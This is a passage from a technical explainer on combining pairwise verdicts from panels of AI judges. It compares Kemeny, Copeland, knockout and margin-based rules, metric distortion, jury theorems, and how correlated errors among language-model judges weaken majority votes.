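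On 2,000 problems, each with 100 items and eight random rankings, Gurobi took 25 hours to find the exact answers, or about 45 seconds per problem. The network finished all 2,000 in 0.88 seconds, and its rankings contradicted about 1% more pairwise preferences than the optimal rankings did. For the best older heuristic, the figure was about 1.4%.

A ranking with a near-optimal score can still have a different winner from the exact Kemeny ranking, so a developer who wants one answer can't rely on the score. The team also combined eight rankings of 100 countries, based on measures such as population, peace and innovation. The exact Kemeny ranking put Switzerland first. The network's ranking scored within 1% of it but put Germany first and Switzerland third. The other four heuristics listed also failed to put Switzerland first.

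Small panels can also be harder for heuristics than large ones. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) splits large components into pieces, solves each piece exactly and joins the results. With 50 options and pieces of up to 20 options, the best version of this method found a Kemeny ranking in 98 of 100 problems with 20 voters, but in 35 of 100 with five voters.

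Some heuristics also lose the main advantage of Kemeny's rule, which is that it always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) describes a heuristic that gives each option a rating and adjusts the ratings by gradient descent. On real data sets with up to 500 options, it ranked an existing Condorcet winner first 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the number of options, whereas counting pairwise wins always finds that winner.

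In these results, exact Kemeny rankings become hard to compute at around a hundred answers, and only when the judges are few or close to random. Jin and colleagues ran out of time to compute exact rankings for their tests with up to 150 items. For 16 answers, dynamic programming has only 65,536 subsets to consider.

Even at a hundred answers, collecting the verdicts can take longer than solving the problem. Five judges make 49,500 calls. If each call takes two seconds and the developer runs a hundred at a time, the calls take more than 16 minutes, compared with 45 seconds for the solver on random rankings.

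Estimating the margins from a sample of verdicts saves judge calls but adds error, on top of any error from an approximate solver. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) shows that if the exact ranking for the estimated margins is within ρ of the true optimum, and the solver's ranking is within α of the best score on those estimates, the final ranking is within ρ + α of the true optimum. An exact solver removes only α, which may be the smaller of the two errors.

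### How many pairs the fast rules need

A developer can find a Condorcet winner without comparing every pair of answers. The first step is a knockout tournament, in which the loser of each comparison drops out. With n answers, this takes n − 1 comparisons and leaves the only answer that could be the Condorcet winner, since every other answer has lost. The developer then compares the survivor with the answers it hasn't met. The total is at most 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 comparisons, where ⌊log₂ n⌋ is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, and no method can guarantee fewer. The table gives the number of judge calls when five judges see each pair in both orders.

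| Answers | Knockout only | Knockout and check | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 110 | 280 |
| 16 | 150 | 260 | 1,200 |
| 64 | 630 | 1,200 | 20,160 |
| 100 | 990 | 1,920 | 49,500 |

If the check succeeds, the developer can stop, because every Condorcet-consistent rule would choose the same answer. If it fails, the verdicts still count towards the full table. With ten answers, a successful check takes 15 comparisons instead of 45.

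Without a Condorcet winner, the fast rules can require comparing a large share of all pairs. Suppose 51 of a hundred answers all beat the other 49, and each of the 51 beats 25 others in its own group. The 51 form the Smith set and tie for the highest Copeland score. Reversing any one of the 2,499 results between the two groups would add an answer to the Smith set and remove one from the Copeland winners. A method that must find either set exactly therefore has to check all 2,499 pairs.

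Palash Dey proved in 2017 that finding the Smith set, the uncovered set or all Copeland winners among n answers takes a number of comparisons proportional to n² in the worst case. He also showed that if the Smith set has at most k members, a number roughly proportional to nk log n is enough. This is far fewer comparisons when k is small, but noisy verdicts can put nearly every answer in the Smith set, and then the advantage disappears.

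Finding one uncovered answer takes fewer comparisons than finding them all. Jian Shen, Li Sheng and Jie Wu showed in 2003 that on the order of n^(3/2) comparisons are enough for n answers, and that any deterministic method needs at least on the order of n^(4/3) in the worst case.

### Finding a Condorcet winner from noisy votes

These counts assume that each majority verdict is fixed. Researchers who study "dueling bandits" instead treat each comparison as a random vote and ask how many votes are needed to identify the Condorcet winner with a given confidence. Closer pairs need more votes. If an answer wins a vote with probability 1/2 + Δ, the number of votes needed to confirm that it is ahead is proportional to 1/Δ².

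Testing the Condorcet winner against every rival takes many votes if one rival is nearly as good. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, use the fact that an answer can't be the Condorcet winner if it loses to any other answer. Suppose a rival gets 49% of votes against the Condorcet winner but only 10% against some third answer. The first comparison takes about 1,600 times as many votes as the second, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the distance from 50%.

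Finding that third answer is the difficult part. The algorithm scores every remaining candidate, partly by searching for an opponent that clearly beats it and partly by estimating how it does in its weaker comparisons with other candidates. It then discards the lowest-scoring eighth and repeats. Saad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of votes needed and a matching lower limit, so no method can do much better. The algorithm can reduce the number of votes by as much as a factor of n compared with an earlier method.

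Two of the assumptions fit a judge panel poorly. The method assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, so its guarantee doesn't cover cycles. It also needs fresh, independent votes, but an AI judge asked the same question again may repeat the same mistake, and a panel of five has only five different judges to ask.

### Knockout tournaments as a cheap alternative

The developer can also skip the check and accept the winner of the knockout. This rule is Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner wins every comparison. The knockout's winner also always comes from the Smith set, because a chain of wins leads from it to every other answer.

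However, the winner depends on the draw. The four answers in the example can meet in three brackets. Answer a wins if it first meets b or c, and b wins if a first meets d. Answer c, which Kemeny's rule picks, can never win, because a champion needs two wins and c beats only d.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested this approach on AI-written answers. Their method takes eight answers from one model and runs a knockout in which five AI judges vote on each match. The judges are the same model with different instructions, such as to look for mistakes, check domain knowledge or test edge cases. Each judge sees the pair in both orders and may express no preference. If its preference changes with the order, the method picks one of the two at random, and it also breaks tied matches at random. The selection takes 70 calls, compared with 280 if the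 judges compared every pair of answers.

The team compared the tournament with taking the most common answer, using a trained reward model, and having the same five judges approve or reject each answer separately. The tournament did best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. With GPT-5.2's answers to Harvard–MIT competition mathematics problems, it was right 39.8% of the time, compared with 36.6% for separate approvals and 26.9% for the most common answer. When the task was to give a legal chess move, it reached 70%, compared with 62% for separate approvals.

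Much of the gain came from the judges' different instructions. When the team replaced the five instructions with a general question about which solution was better, asked five times, accuracy fell to 31.2% on mathematics and 61.7% on the chess task.

The draw mattered little in these tests. Accuracy on the mathematics problems ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% across five random brackets. Guan and Du explain that most problems had several correct answers among the eight candidates, so losing one early did little harm. Individual judges were also fairly consistent, and their preferences formed no cycle in 89% to 98% of the sets of three answers. When they ran all 28 comparisons for each chess problem, Copeland's rule did only slightly better than the knockout.

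A knockout is riskier when only one answer is right. The panel preferred the correct answer in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If the rate is 80% and errors are independent, a single correct answer among eight wins all three rounds about half the time, and one among 64 wins all six rounds about a quarter of the time. If all pairs are compared, the correct answer can still come first after losing a match to one bad verdict.

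Comparing the number of calls also understates the computing and time a knockout needs relative to separate approvals. Each call includes two answers, and each match must be judged with the answers in both orders, so Guan and Du estimate that a knockout uses up to about four times as much input text. The rounds must also run one after another, while separate approvals can all run at once.

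## How far a fast rule's choice can lie from Kemeny's

In the example with five judges and four answers, Kemeny's ranking is c, d, a, b, which contradicts 11 of the 30 verdicts. The Copeland winners, a and b, take the last two places in that ranking. The uncovered set excludes c because b covers it. A developer who used either rule would reject Kemeny's winner but would lose little by Kemeny's measure. The best order that starts with b contradicts one more verdict than Kemeny's ranking does, and the best that starts with a contradicts two more.

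Maximin, Schulze's rule and ranked pairs are fast and also choose c, so the disagreement here comes from ignoring the margins, not from avoiding an NP-hard problem. When all margins are equal, ignoring them discards no information. For example, every majority is 2–1 in Peters's panel of three judges and six answers. The only Copeland winner there is A, with four wins, and it is also one of the two Kemeny winners.

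### Kemeny winners and the uncovered set

Kemeny winners always belong to the Smith set, as shown earlier. Whether they also belong to the uncovered set depends on the margins.

With equal margins, Kemeny's rule is the same as Slater's, as Madarasi notes, and the winner is always uncovered. To see why, suppose an order starts with x although y covers x, and swap the two. The swap corrects the pair x and y. Otherwise it only affects answers that stood between them. Let z be one of these:

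- If x and y both beat z, or z beats both, the swap corrects one pair and reverses another, so nothing changes overall.
- If y beats z and z beats x, the swap corrects both pairs.
- x can't beat z while z beats y, because y beats everything that x beats.

The swap therefore always leaves fewer reversed arrows, so the original order was not the best.

When margins are unequal, correcting one arrow may remove less reversed margin than reversing another adds. Swapping c and b in the example's Kemeny ranking gives b, d, a, c. The swap corrects three arrows with a margin of 1 each (b over c, b over d and a over c), but it reverses two with a margin of 3 each (c over d and a over b). The total margin of the reversed arrows rises from 3 to 6.

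Fifteen consistent judges can produce the same six margins, so the inconsistent judges in the example are not the cause. One of the fifteen ranks the answers c, d, a, b. The other fourteen form seven pairs, each of which adds 2 to one margin by the 1953 method described earlier.

Under a stricter definition of covering, y covers x only if y beats x and y's margin against every other answer is at least as good as x's. Then the swap always improves the order, so no answer covers a Kemeny winner in this sense. De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000) introduced a weighted uncovered set in *Choosing from a weighted tournament* and found that it contains most of the other solution sets they compared. But such a set excludes fewer answers, and in the example the stricter definition excludes none of the four.

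### Where the margin rules differ from Kemeny's

Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule can also miss Kemeny's winner. Suppose thirteen consistent judges rank four answers as follows:

| Number of judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c, d |
| 4 | b, c, d, a |
| 5 | d, a, b, c |

The arrows are the same as in the five-judge example. All thirteen judges put b above c. Answer a beats b and c by 9–4, d beats a by 9–4, and b and c each beat d by 8–5.

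Ranked pairs locks in the unanimous result and the three 9–4 results, which form no cycle. It then skips both 8–5 results, so d wins. Schulze's rule and maximin also choose d. Kemeny's rule instead minimizes the total margin of the results it reverses. Putting d first reverses its two 8–5 defeats, whose margins add up to 6, while putting a first reverses only its 9–4 defeat by d, whose margin is 5. Kemeny's rule therefore chooses a, with an order that contradicts 27 of the 78 verdicts, while the best order with d first contradicts 28.

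Ranked pairs never overrides a large majority to preserve several smaller ones, but Kemeny's rule does if the smaller ones add up to more. Here they add up to more only because b and c have the same results against a and d. If the developer removed c, Kemeny's rule would also choose d. This sensitivity to near-duplicates matters more when someone can submit them on purpose.

A majority could also object to Kemeny's choice of a in this case. Nine judges prefer d to a, and every chain of majorities from a back to d includes a weaker 8–5 result. Copeland's rule ties a and b for first place, which includes Kemeny's winner, while the margin rules do not select it. Using more of the information in the verdicts therefore doesn't always bring a rule closer to Kemeny's.

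### What a different winner costs in verdicts

Moving an answer x to the front of the Kemeny ranking can make the ranking worse, by Kemeny's measure, only on the pairs that x lost. A Copeland winner among n answers loses at most (n − 1)/2 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so choosing it instead of Kemeny's winner can add contradictions on at most one pair in n. With a hundred answers and five judges, that is at most 245 of 24,750 verdicts, or about 1%.

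This is reassuring for Copeland's rule, but it also shows that Kemeny's objective depends little on the first answer when the list is long. In a list of a hundred answers, each one appears in only 2% of the pairs. Suppose the Kemeny ranking contradicts 20% of the verdicts. Moving its first answer to last place, even if that answer is a Condorcet winner, would raise this to at most 22%, so the new ranking's score would be within 10% of the best. A guarantee about a whole ranking's score therefore doesn't ensure that its first answer is a good choice.

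Phung and Hamel prove that ranking the answers by Copeland score contradicts at most four times as many verdicts as the Kemeny ranking does, if each judge gives a consistent ranking. If judges can be inconsistent, the factor rises to nine. Ranking by total votes stays within a factor of five in both cases. In experiments, the Copeland ranking usually contradicts fewer verdicts than the total-vote ranking.

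The proof for consistent judges compares positions. It assigns each answer its number of majority defeats and defines an answer's position in a ranking as the number of answers above it.

1. The number of pairs on which two rankings disagree is at most the sum, over all answers, of the difference between the answer's positions in the two.
2. The Copeland ranking fits the defeat counts at least as well as any judge's ranking does. So the total difference between its positions and a judge's is at most twice the total difference between the defeat counts and that judge's positions.
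3. For each answer, the defeat count and the judge's position differ by at most the number of pairs involving that answer on which the judge was in the minority. Adding this up over all answers counts each such pair twice.

The Copeland ranking therefore contradicts at most 2 × 2 = 4 times as many verdicts as there are minority votes, and every ranking contradicts at least as many as there are minority votes.

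These factors are too large to be useful unless the panel mostly agrees. If the Kemeny ranking contradicts a quarter of the verdicts, a factor of four allows a ranking that contradicts all of them. In the example, the Kemeny ranking contradicts 37%, but the fast rules do better than their guarantees. Depending on how the developer breaks ties, the Copeland ranking contradicts between 13 and 19 verdicts, and the ranking by total votes contradicts between 11 and 17.

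Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that for any fixed percentage above zero, some polynomial-time method always finds a ranking whose score is within that percentage of the optimum. This is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme. It also covers inconsistent judges, but its running time grows so steeply as the percentage shrinks that it is mainly of theoretical interest. In the example, a 5% guarantee would force the exact Kemeny ranking, because one extra contradicted verdict would already put the score 9% from the optimum. If the Kemeny ranking of a hundred answers contradicts 5,000 verdicts, a 5% guarantee allows 250 more, which is enough to change the winner.

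### Metric distortion

Kemeny's rule is defined to minimise contradicted verdicts, so no other rule can beat it on that measure. Metric distortion is a measure independent of any one rule's objective. It treats judges and answers as points in a space and assumes that each judge prefers the nearer of two answers. The best answer is the one with the smallest average distance from the judges, but a rule has to choose using only the verdicts. Its distortion is the largest possible ratio between the average distance of its choice and that of the best answer.

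The space need not be real. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that a rule with a good guarantee in every space that fits the verdicts is unlikely to behave unreasonably. For AI judges, the distance between a judge and an answer can represent how poor the judge considers that answer. If a judge's verdicts form a cycle, the judge must be equally far from every answer in it.

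Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose one judge prefers x, another prefers y, and the rule chooses x. The judge who prefers y might be exactly at y, and the other judge might be halfway between the two answers, at distance 1 from each. Then the total distance from the judges is 1 + 2 = 3 for x and 1 for y. If the rule chooses y instead, the same example works with the names exchanged, so every rule that makes a fixed choice has a distortion of at least 3. A coin flip would have an expected total distance of 2 here.

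If at least half of the judges prefer answer x to answer y, the judges' total distance to x is at most three times their total distance to y. Each judge who prefers y can be matched with a different judge who prefers x. The first judge's distance to x is at most their distance to y plus the distance between x and y, and the distance between x and y is at most twice the matched judge's distance to y. Adding these bounds over all judges gives the factor of three. A Condorcet winner's total distance from the judges is therefore at most three times that of the best answer.

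Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, extended this to chains of majorities. If a chain from x to y passes through ℓ answers, counting both ends, x costs at most 2ℓ − 1 times as much as y. This gives different guarantees for the different sets:

- **Uncovered answers.** The chain never needs more than three answers, so the limit is 5. This covers Copeland's rule and also Slater's, which *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) groups with it.
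- **The Smith set.** The chain may have to pass through all n answers, so the limit is 2n − 1, or 199 for a hundred answers.
- **Kemeny's rule.** Each answer in a Kemeny ranking beats the next one, since otherwise swapping them would improve the order. If the best answer is in place k, the winner costs at most 2k − 1 times as much. This argument gives no fixed limit that holds for every number of answers.

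This argument gives the fast Copeland rule a guarantee that it does not give Kemeny's. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule do worse than Copeland's when there are many answers. Researchers originally conjectured that ranked pairs had a distortion of 3, and *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is true for up to four answers. But *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) gives a counterexample with five, and a series of larger ones in which the distortion of both rules approaches 5. Kempe then proved that the distortion of both rules grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of answers. Under both rules, a chain of large majorities leads from the winner to any answer that beat it, but that chain can be very long.

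Vote shares tighten these limits. If a share p of the judges prefers x to y, then x's total distance from the judges is at most 2/p − 1 times y's. If a share p prefers x to some third answer and a share q prefers that answer to y, the limit is the larger of 2/p − 1 and 1 + 2/q. In the five-judge example, two of the five judges preferred c to b, which gives a limit of 2/0.4 − 1 = 4. Answer b lost 4–1 to a, but three judges preferred b to d and all five preferred d to a, which gives a limit of 3. The lowest limits that Kempe's formulas give against every rival are 3 for b, 3.5 for a, 4 for c and about 4.3 for d. Answer b has the lowest limit but Kemeny's rule puts it last, so the two measures can rank answers quite differently from the same thirty verdicts. The limits don't prove that b is the better choice, since the true worst cases may be lower.

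### Rules designed for low distortion

Researchers have since designed rules to reduce distortion. The table shows the best known results, which depend on the information available to the rule and whether it may choose at random. A range means the best possible value lies between the two numbers.

| What the rule can see | Fixed choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority winner of each pair | 5 | 4 |
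| Vote shares for each pair | 3.18 to 3.83 | 3 |
| Each judge's full ranking | 3 | 2.113 to 2.125 |

Kemeny's rule uses only the vote shares, so its distortion is at least 3.18. Lin and Wang (2026) proved this lower bound with a panel of 17 answers in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*. They also proved an upper bound for a rule that runs in polynomial time, and that bound improves to about 3.33 with five or six answers.

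An earlier step was the weighted uncovered set, which has a distortion of about 4.24, according to *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019). An answer belongs to this set if, for every rival, at least 38.2% of the judges prefer the answer either to the rival or to some third answer that at least 61.8% prefer to the rival. In the example, the set is {a, b, c}, which includes Kemeny's winner, unlike the ordinary uncovered set.

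*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) proved that a deterministic rule can achieve a metric distortion of 3 when it has full rankings. Plurality Veto is a simple rule that does so. Each answer starts with one point for every judge who ranks it first, and the judges take turns removing a point from the answer they like least among those that still have points. The last answer to run out of points wins. The rule assumes consistent judges, because a judge whose verdicts form a cycle may have no least favourite.

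For random choices, the maximal lottery achieves the 3 in the table. Cai and colleagues changed the game behind the lottery and came close to the best possible value with full rankings. In one version, the first player draws two answers from the same lottery, the second player names one, and a random judge picks a favourite among the three. The first player's best lottery has a distortion of 7/3, and the developer only needs to know how often each answer is the favourite in each group of three.

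A developer who needs a whole ranking can fill it one place at a time by applying a rule repeatedly. Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026) studied this method in *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* for cases where the rule knows how much each place matters to each voter. Repeating a generalised form of Plurality Veto keeps the distortion at 3, while repeating a Copeland rule gives a distortion between 5 and 7.

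### Merging two panels

One advantage of Kemeny's rule over fast Condorcet-consistent rules such as ranked pairs is that it satisfies reinforcement. If two panels judging the same answers produce the same ranking, it seems natural that merging the panels should not change it. Reinforcement requires that whenever two panels have any chosen rankings in common, the merged panel chooses exactly those rankings.

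Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement because the number of verdicts an order contradicts in a merged panel is the sum of the numbers it contradicts in the two original panels. An order that minimises both numbers also minimises the total, and any order that doesn't minimise both has a higher total. This holds even when judges are inconsistent.

Ranked pairs fails the test. The table gives the margins for two panels of seven judges, some of whom are inconsistent, and for the merged panel.

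| Result | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| w beats x | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| w beats y | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| x beats z | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| y beats z | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| x beats y | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| z beats w | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first panel, ranked pairs locks in w over x and x over z, so it has to skip z over w. In the second, it locks in w over y and y over z, so it again has to skip z over w. The ranking is w, x, y, z in both panels. In the merged panel, z over w is among the largest majorities, so ranked pairs locks it in and skips both of z's defeats. The ranking becomes z, w, x, y, which moves z from last to first. Kemeny's rule gives w, x, y, z in all three cases.

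H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule that satisfies reinforcement, treats all answers alike, and respects majorities between adjacent answers. The last condition means that an answer never ranks directly below one it beats, and that swapping two adjacent answers that tie gives another chosen ranking.

However, Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement only for whole rankings, so two panels can choose the same winner separately and a different one when merged. Suppose ten judges compare three answers. Four rank them x, y, z, three rank them y, z, x, and three rank them z, x, y. The majorities form a cycle, and Kemeny's rule overrides the smallest, z's 6–4 win over x, to give the ranking x, y, z. In a second panel, three judges rank the answers x, z, y and two rank them z, y, x, so x is the Condorcet winner and Kemeny's rule chooses it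 again. But in the merged panel of fifteen, z beats both x and y by 8–7, so Kemeny's rule must choose z.

Every Condorcet-consistent rule has this problem. Suppose six judges are split evenly among the three rankings in the first panel. The rule has to choose at least one answer, and since the three answers are in symmetrical positions, we can call it x. Then two judges who rank the answers x, z, y and one who ranks them z, y, x join the panel. On their own, these three would make x the Condorcet winner, but in the merged panel z beats both other answers 5–4, so the rule must choose z.

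A developer who wants one answer therefore benefits from reinforcement only when two panels agree on the whole order, which is unlikely with a hundred answers. If the developer instead chooses the answer with the most total votes, an answer that wins in both panels also wins when their votes are combined, because it has the highest combined total. But this rule can fail to choose a Condorcet winner.

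## Finding the correct answer when judges err, separately or together

A Kemeny ranking contradicts the fewest verdicts, but an overseer wants the correct answer. If judges are right more often than not and err independently, their verdicts are good evidence of the correct answer, and Kemeny's rule is arguably the best way to use that evidence. This argument is weaker for AI judges, because they often make the same mistakes.

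### The jury theorem

Suppose three judges compare two answers, each judge is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five judges and 90.1% with nine.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if every judge has the same accuracy, above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) derives this from the law of large numbers. As the panel grows, the share of judges who are right settles near each judge's accuracy.

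Judges may also differ in accuracy. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, considers a committee with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. The best rule gives a member with accuracy p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so each strong member's vote counts about 5.4 times as much as a weak member's. With these weights the committee is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for one strong member alone and 87.7% for all five with equal votes.

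### Kemeny's ranking as the most likely order

Condorcet's model for three or more options assumes that they have a true order. Each judge gets each pair right with the same probability p, above one half, independently of every other verdict. If an order contradicts d of the N verdicts, the probability of seeing those verdicts when that order is the true one is proportional to:

p^(N − d) × (1 − p)^d

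This is highest when d is lowest, whatever the value of p, so the Kemeny ranking is the most likely order. Condorcet's instructions for more than three options were obscure, but Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, identified the statistically correct rule behind them. If judges differ in accuracy, the same argument applies after weighting their votes as above.

In the example with five judges and four answers, suppose each verdict has a 75% chance of being right. Each extra contradiction then makes an order a third as likely. The Kemeny ranking c, d, a, b contradicts 11 verdicts, so it is three times as likely as the most likely order that starts with b or d, which contradicts 12. If all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand, adding up the probabilities of the six orders that start with each answer gives c a 52.5% chance of being the best, d 22.5%, b 17.5% and a 7.5%. Kemeny's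 choice of c therefore has almost a one in two chance of being wrong, even if every assumption holds.

### The most likely best answer

A developer who needs one answer wants the one most likely to be best, which may not be the first answer in the most likely order. In the earlier panel, three judges rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x, so the Kemeny ranking is x, y, z. If each verdict is right 75% of the time, x is also the answer most likely to be best, with a 69% chance. But if each verdict is right only 55% of the time, y has a 44% chance of being best and x has 40%. At that accuracy, the two orders that start with y are almost as likely as x, y, z. The other order that starts with x is x, z, y, which is less likely because it contradicts the unanimous verdict for y over z.

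Young observed in 1988 that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, report that his calculation appears to be flawed, because it treats the true comparisons as if they could form cycles. They also describe a later correction. When verdicts are nearly random, the most likely best answer is always a Borda winner, and when verdicts are almost always right, it is always a Kemeny winner. Finding the most likely best answer is NP-hard for accuracies in between.

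No Condorcet-consistent rule, including Kemeny's, always finds the most likely best answer under a model with independent judges. If x is the most likely best answer given each of two panels' verdicts separately, it must also be the most likely given both together, because the probabilities multiply. The previous section showed that every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes breaks this requirement. *Truth-Tracking in Voting* (Rey, 2021) uses the same kind of argument and reports that neither Copeland's rule nor ranked pairs is a maximum-likelihood rule for the winner or for the ranking.

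These models also assume that the wrong answers have a true order, which may not hold for a mathematics problem with one correct answer. Suppose a verdict is right with probability p when one of the two answers is correct, and is a coin flip when both are wrong. Verdicts between other answers are then no evidence about whether x is correct, so the answer most likely to be correct is the one with the most votes in total. In the example above, y has seven votes and x has six, so at 75% accuracy y is three times as likely as x to be correct, although a majority prefers x. This favours the Borda count, but only if nobody adds weak answers to change the totals. In one of Young's examples, adding three options that lose to all of the original three reverses the Borda order of those three.

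Elkind and Shah study a model that is easier to compute. Each pair has its own correct verdict, and these verdicts may form a cycle, as they might if answers differ in several qualities. The probability that an answer truly beats all the others is then the product of its probabilities of truly beating each one. Answer c lost two pairs 3–2 and won one 4–1, so with the odds worked out earlier for 75% accuracy, its probability is 1/4 × 1/4 × 27/28, or 6%. The probability is 2% for b, 0.9% for d and 0.3% for a, which leaves a 91% chance that no answer truly beats all the others.

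When judges are almost always right, the best choice under this model is the answer whose defeats have the smallest total margin. This is Tideman's rule, which takes one pass through the margins and also chooses c in the example. Elkind and Shah prove that the best ranking that puts its winner first contradicts at most twice as many verdicts as the Kemeny ranking.

### How many judges each rule needs

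Other rules may also find the true order if there are enough judges. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many judges each rule needs. They assume that each judge compares every pair as in Condorcet's model and starts again if the results contain a cycle, so every judge gives a consistent ranking.

The analysis covers every rule that returns the majority order whenever the majority verdicts form one, including Kemeny's, Slater's, Copeland's and Schulze's rules and ranked pairs. With enough judges, all the majority verdicts are probably right, and then these rules all return the true order. The table shows how the number of judges needed for a given level of confidence grows with the number of answers, n.

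| Rule | Judges needed to recover the whole order |
|---|---|
| Kemeny | proportional to log n, and no rule needs fewer judges |
| Copeland, Schulze, ranked pairs, Slater | proportional to log n |
| Borda count | at most proportional to n² log n |
| Most first places | at least exponential in n |

Counting first places does badly because the worst answers almost never come first, so the rule can't rank them against each other. That matters less to a developer who wants only the best answer.

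Suppose all verdicts are independent and right 75% of the time. A 95% chance that every majority verdict is right requires 21 judges for four answers and 63 for a hundred. With a hundred answers, 37 judges are enough for a 95% chance that the best answer beats all the others, and any Condorcet-consistent rule will choose an answer that does.

Most panels are much smaller. With five such judges, the majority is right on all six pairs of four answers 52% of the time, and on all 45 pairs of ten answers less than 1% of the time. The theorem proves that as answers are added, the number of judges needed grows at the same rate for the fast rules as for Kemeny. It doesn't show how much accuracy the fast rules lose with a panel of five.

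### Nine judges worth about two

Adding judges helps much less if they tend to make the same errors. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

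For each pair of judges, Kohli measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. Let r be the average over all pairs. The average of k judges' errors then varies as much as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On MNLI, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five judges with the same correlation are worth 1.95. Adding more judges with this correlation can't raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6 independent judges.

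The panel was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items, and its best judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The best judge clearly beat the panel on SNLI, by 84.2% to 77.7%, and on AlphaNLI, by 91.2% to 88.7%. A developer would need correct labels to know which judge was best.

The MNLI results for each vote split show how much shared errors weaken a large majority. The table omits the few items on which the judges gave all three labels.

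| Split | Items | Majority right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

A unanimous panel was therefore wrong about one time in eleven. The 5–4 figure can fall below half because there were three possible labels.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the 94%.

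Kohli then tried to close this gap by weighting the votes. One method weighted judges by their measured accuracy, and another, Dawid–Skene, estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap across the three datasets and RewardBench, a set of comparisons between two answers. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

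Newer models, whose errors may be more or less correlated, have replaced these nine. The tests also covered only labels and single preferences. No judge compared three or more answers to the same question in pairs, so the results don't show whether shared errors make cycles more or less common.

### Methods that model shared errors

Other researchers have had more success by modelling the dependence between judges directly. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) use a model with a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together. They fit the model to the votes without using correct labels. The table gives the accuracy of ten judges on three yes-or-no tasks.

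| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Best Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

How evenly the judges split can be evidence about the correct answer. Suppose the judges nearly all vote the same way on toxic comments, sometimes wrongly, but split more evenly on harmless ones. A lopsided vote then suggests that the comment is toxic, even if most judges called it harmless. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases a rule that assumes judges err independently can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges are added, while the best rule's error rate falls to zero.

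This advantage may not carry over to comparisons between two answers. If the order of the answers is random, "the first is better" and "the second is better" are interchangeable, so the size of the majority can't by itself favour either verdict. The terms for pairs of judges then cancel, and the best rule in this model is a weighted vote. The weights still account for dependence between judges, but the gain could be smaller than in the table.

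*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a judge's score reflects both true quality and hidden factors that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers. The method uses correlations between judges' scores to separate links between particular judges from factors that many judges share. By default, it treats the strongest shared factor as quality. On 12 benchmarks, some of which use pairwise preferences, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the judges.

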